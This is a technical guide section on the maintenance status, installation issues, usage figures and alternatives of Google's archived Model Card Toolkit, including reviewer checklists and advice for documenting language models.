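Bhat and colleagues conjecture that the toolkit found so few users because it reports statistics well but offers little help with intentions, concerns and ethical questions. There are other possible reasons, such as the effort of setting up TFX, but their explanation fits the census notebook, where the toolkit generates the statistics and a person writes the intended uses and ethical considerations.

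### Checks for a reviewer

- Work out what a constant guess would score, overall and in each slice, and compare the model's accuracy with it.
- Find the false positive and false negative rates, and the threshold behind them.
- List the groups the model will affect and look for the ones with no results. Check how many examples each of the others has.
- Pick one figure and trace it to its run. Make sure that the version on the card is the version in use.
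- Read the use cases, limitations and ethical considerations, and ask whether the same sentences would fit any other model. If they would, send them back.
- Look for blanks, inconsistent labels, and warnings that predate the last retraining.
- If a language model drafted any of the text, check each claim against its source, starting with intended users and ethics.
- Give the card to someone outside the project and ask them when they would not use the model.

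## Deciding whether to use the toolkit now

A new project should generally not adopt the toolkit. Its code hasn't changed since July 2023, and the archived repository can't accept fixes. A team that already has it working can reasonably keep it for a while if they freeze the versions of the software it depends on and save their cards in a format that other programs can read.

### How maintenance ended

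On 16 August 2022, Google announced that it was moving both the library and its pipeline component to TFX Addons, a volunteer group that builds extensions for TFX. Crowe (2022) made the announcement on the group's mailing list, in *Model Cards coming to TFX-Addons!*, and asked for a team to "assume ownership of the code". Four people volunteered within a day.

The library stayed in its own repository. According to codesue, the volunteers planned to update the contributor guide, add automated checks and look for ways to cut the number of required packages, which slowed installation and caused conflicts. The group was still recruiting the following February, when TensorFlow's *Extend your TFX pipeline with TFX-Addons* (2023) invited newcomers to its regular calls.

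After ModelCardGenerator moved to the TFX Addons package in version 2.0.0, generating a card from each pipeline run required two volunteer projects to stay compatible with each other and with TFX.

The last code push to the toolkit came on 26 July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software. The owner archived the repository on 27 September 2024. One unfinished job was to give the toolkit its own documentation site, as planned in codesue's *Move documentation from tensorflow.org*. Nobody had taken on the task when the repository was archived, which may be why some of TensorFlow's pages still describe functions that later versions removed.

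TFX Addons, where ModelCardGenerator moved, is no longer maintained either. Its last push was on 18 June 2024, and its owner had archived it by 6 April 2026, when PT-Edge, a site that scores open-source projects, recorded its status.

Anyone can still download the archived toolkit, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets a team copy and change the code. But the team would have to maintain its own copy, because the volunteers have stopped maintaining the original.

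### What an installation delivers

The installation command may not install the version that the documentation describes. The README on the Model Card Toolkit GitHub page covers version 2.0.0, but TensorFlow's page on PyPI, where Python users normally get packages, offered version 1.3.2. The 1.3.2 page treats ModelCardGenerator as part of the toolkit and gives a single installation command. The 2.0.0 README describes a basic package that works with any machine learning library, plus an optional set of TensorFlow packages. Developers should therefore check which version is installed before copying any example.

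Both pages also suggest adding `--use-deprecated=legacy-resolver` to the install command when using version 20.3 or later of pip, Python's package installer. Version 20.3 stopped installing packages whose requirements conflict. The flag restores the older method, which could install them anyway, but the conflict remains and may cause a failure later, perhaps while the toolkit is reading an evaluation.

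For anyone using the toolkit with TFX, the bigger problem is the age of the libraries around it. TensorFlow's *TFX* lists the versions that its developers have tested together. TFX 1.13.0 belongs to the newest series available when the toolkit's code last changed, as the release dates in piwheels' *tensorflow-metadata*, a listing for one of TFX's companion libraries, indicate. Here is that set beside the current one:

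| Software | Set from the toolkit's last months | Current set |
|---|---|---|
| TFX | 1.13.0 | 1.21.0 |
| Python | 3.8 to 3.9 | 3.10 to 3.12 |
| TensorFlow | 2.12 | 2.21 |
| MLMD | 1.13.1 | 1.21.0 |
| TFDV | 1.13.0 | 1.21.0 |
| TFMA | 0.44.0 | 0.52.0 |

No version of Python appears in both columns. A team can match the toolkit's period by running Python 3.9, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025, or it can use a current Python and test whether the toolkit works with libraries that are three years newer. According to TensorFlow, untested combinations may also work, but nobody will fix the toolkit if it doesn't.

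The basic package is more likely to work, because someone who types in every value doesn't need TFX, TFMA or TFDV. It still needs protobuf for its data files, and the current TFX release moved to protobuf 6 after the toolkit's maintainers had left. Creating a card with one metric and one plot, saving it, loading it again and exporting the page is a quick test, and it shows much more than a successful import does.

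### How many people used it

The public figures suggest modest interest and very little visible use.

| Measure | Figure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub | 427 | People who bookmarked the project |
| Forks | 87 | Copies of the repository, whether or not anyone changed them |
| Committers | 22 | People or accounts that contributed code |
| Downloads in one month, mid-2024 | 1,182 | Installations, including automatic ones |
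| Dependent repositories, mid-2024 | 76 | Public projects that list the toolkit as a requirement |

The first three figures come from a January 2025 snapshot by Ecosyste.ms, and the other two from Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*.

The toolkit averages about 39 downloads a day. One company whose test server reinstalls its packages for every code change could account for much of that, so the toolkit might have a handful of users or several hundred.

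The 76 dependent repositories are weak evidence of use, because all but three of the listed projects are copies of a single Google research repository. That repository has a folder for a sign language detector with a requirements file that names the toolkit, and every copy includes that file. The other three projects are an exercise from a machine learning course, another sign language detector and a small project on detecting "important activity". This is consistent with the single repository that Bhat and colleagues found.

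A bank or hospital that used the toolkit would probably have kept its pipeline private, and neither count would include it. But none of these figures identifies an organisation that relied on the toolkit in production, so prospective users have no public example to learn from.

The commit history helps explain why volunteers struggled to keep the project going. One account made about 65 percent of the 240 commits, while the other 21 committers averaged about four each. The 65 percent figure comes from the project's "development distribution score" on Ecosyste.ms, which is 0.35 and equals one minus the busiest committer's share of all commits.

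VerifyML, a tool for checking models, and Intel's Model Card Generator both reused parts of the toolkit's design or code. Either may suit a team that likes the toolkit's approach, but software built on the toolkit can have the same old requirements. The date of each tool's latest release and the Python versions it supports are the first things to check.

### TFX and MLMD in 2026

The libraries the toolkit depends on are in better shape than the toolkit itself. *Upgrade MLMD to align with TF 2.21.0* (vkarampudi, 2026) proposed a large update to MLMD on 13 May. *Prepare TFX for TensorFlow 2.21.0 compatibility* (vkarampudi, 2026) proposed a matching update to TFX four days later.

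Both proposals were still open in the second half of May, but the work they describe has since been released. TensorFlow has published MLMD 1.21.0 with builds for Python 3.10 to 3.13, and the notes in its *TFX 1.21.0 Release* list many of the same changes as the TFX proposal. The 1.21.0 series probably came out around the middle of 2026, since the companion library's 1.21.0 release is dated 9 June.

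Recent versions of MLMD leave out ZetaSQL, a database query engine that earlier versions included. This broke some of TFX's metadata searches, including those that trace an output back through the steps that produced it. TFX 1.21.0 detects when ZetaSQL is missing and uses Python instead to follow the links between artifacts and executions.

The toolkit also follows such links to get from a model to its evaluation. The repair is in TFX's code, so it wouldn't help if the toolkit's search needed ZetaSQL. The tests reported with the two proposals cover MLMD and TFX, so they don't show whether the toolkit's search works. To find out, a developer would have to point the toolkit at a store written by the new version and check that it finds the right evaluation.

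Old example models can also break. TFX's Chicago taxi example declared seven categorical inputs but connected only three of them to the network. Earlier software accepted this, but Keras 3, the current version of TensorFlow's model-building library, raises an error. The census model in the toolkit's tutorial has a similar "wide and deep" design, so anyone moving the tutorial notebook to current software should first check the model for unconnected inputs.

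**Kubeflow Pipelines** is a less certain foundation because its developers plan to stop using MLMD. It is an open-source system for running machine learning pipelines, including TFX pipelines, on a cluster of computers. *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs* (HumairAK, 2025) proposes storing the records in Kubeflow Pipelines' own database, which would remove two services that administrators now have to run. The change touches about 550 files and is meant for version 3.0.

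The proposed change hadn't reached the main branch by June 2026. That branch still had MLMD code on 18 June, according to Kubeflow's *Agent Guide*. The proposal targets a side branch, which the developers said they couldn't merge until they had rebuilt the user interface to match. At a January 2026 meeting, Kubeflow's maintainers described version 3.0 as "a bit far off" and decided to release 2.16 first. Kubeflow's 26.03.1 distribution includes version 2.16.1, and the announcement lists a higher message size limit for MLMD among the improvements.

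Once the change arrives, the toolkit won't be able to read Kubeflow's new records, because it can only query MLMD. A TFX team on Kubeflow would need to run a separate MLMD store or give the toolkit the TFMA and TFDV files directly. The proposal leaves the migration of existing MLMD data to later work, and one reviewer called a documented path "critical for existing workloads". Teams that might need to trace an old card back to its run should copy their metadata database before upgrading.

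MLMD has a current release, but Kubeflow isn't the only platform moving away from it. Red Hat removed the MLMD server from the model registry in version 2.23 of OpenShift AI, its commercial machine learning platform. Red Hat's *Support removals* explains that direct access to the database makes the registry simpler and easier to maintain.

### Cards for general-purpose language models

When the toolkit was created, a typical model card described a model with one job, such as finding faces or predicting income. Some of the toolkit's fields don't suit a general-purpose language model, as Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

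The descriptive fields in the toolkit's schema work well enough that an author could fill them with little trouble using Google's text about the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, intended uses and limitations.

The results are harder to fit into the schema. Google's card includes SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, with separate scores for a single attempt and for multiple attempts. The number of attempts is a condition of the test, and the schema has no field for test conditions. It isn't a slice in the toolkit's sense, because both scores cover the same problems. Other conditions that can change a language model's score include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and how much computation it may use before answering.

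An author could write all this into the metric's type, for example "SWE-bench Verified, single attempt, no web search". Readers would understand it, but software comparing two cards would treat the text as a single label, so a slight change in wording would make the same test look like a new one. The safety results are also difficult to record because Google gives them as changes from an earlier model, and a record with a single value has nowhere to name that model.

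Slices are still useful for some questions. Results by language, which have the same form as the census model's results by sex, could show that a model works well in English but badly in Swahili. But somebody has to run those tests outside the toolkit's usual pipeline and import the scores, which leaves the toolkit providing little more than a page template.

### Choosing by task

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
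|---|---|
| The toolkit works and the pipeline rarely changes | Keep it in a frozen environment |
| The team is about to upgrade TFX, Python or Kubeflow | Export the cards first, then replace the toolkit |
| The team uses TFX but has never used the toolkit | Keep TFMA and fill a template with a short script |
| The model will be published on Hugging Face | Use Hugging Face's card tools |
| The team trains its models in Amazon SageMaker | Consider SageMaker Model Cards |
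| The model is a general-purpose language model | Write the card around its benchmarks and their conditions |

**Keeping an installation** means recording the exact version of every package, including dependencies, and storing copies of the files in case a package index stops offering them. The easiest way to do this is with a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Since the old Python no longer gets security fixes, the container should have no network access and should read only the team's own evaluation files. It also helps to keep one finished card as a reference and regenerate it after any change, because a different number means something in the environment has changed.

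A team can also upgrade the rest of its pipeline and leave the toolkit in the old container. This works only if the old version of TFMA can read results written by the new version, so the team should test it with a single evaluation before relying on it.

The best time to export the cards is while the toolkit still runs. The web page preserves what readers saw, and the JSON version preserves the text, numbers and plots for other software. Neither contains the full evaluation, so the team should archive the TFMA results and a copy of the metadata database with them. The team should then check that everything opens on a computer without the toolkit.

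**Writing a small replacement** is practical because TFMA already does the hard part, computing the metrics, and has a current release. A script can put its results into a Jinja template, along with a text file of intended uses and limitations. The team loses the automatic plots and schema checks, but it gets a small amount of code that it understands and can extend with fields the toolkit lacks, such as the reason for choosing each slice.

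**Hugging Face's tools** suit models that a team plans to share on the company's site, where a card is a text file with structured metadata at the top. Hugging Face's Python library fills a template with values that the developer supplies, much as the toolkit does when someone types in the contents. Its training software can also draft a card from the settings and results of a run, but a person still has to explain what the model is for.

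**SageMaker Model Cards** are closer to the toolkit's automatic route. For a model trained in SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, the software can fill in training details from the service's records. People enter the intended uses and a risk rating, and can attach evaluation results. Filling in details automatically depends on staying with Amazon, just as it depended on TFX in the toolkit. A team considering SageMaker Model Cards should export a test card early to see how much of the content it could take elsewhere.
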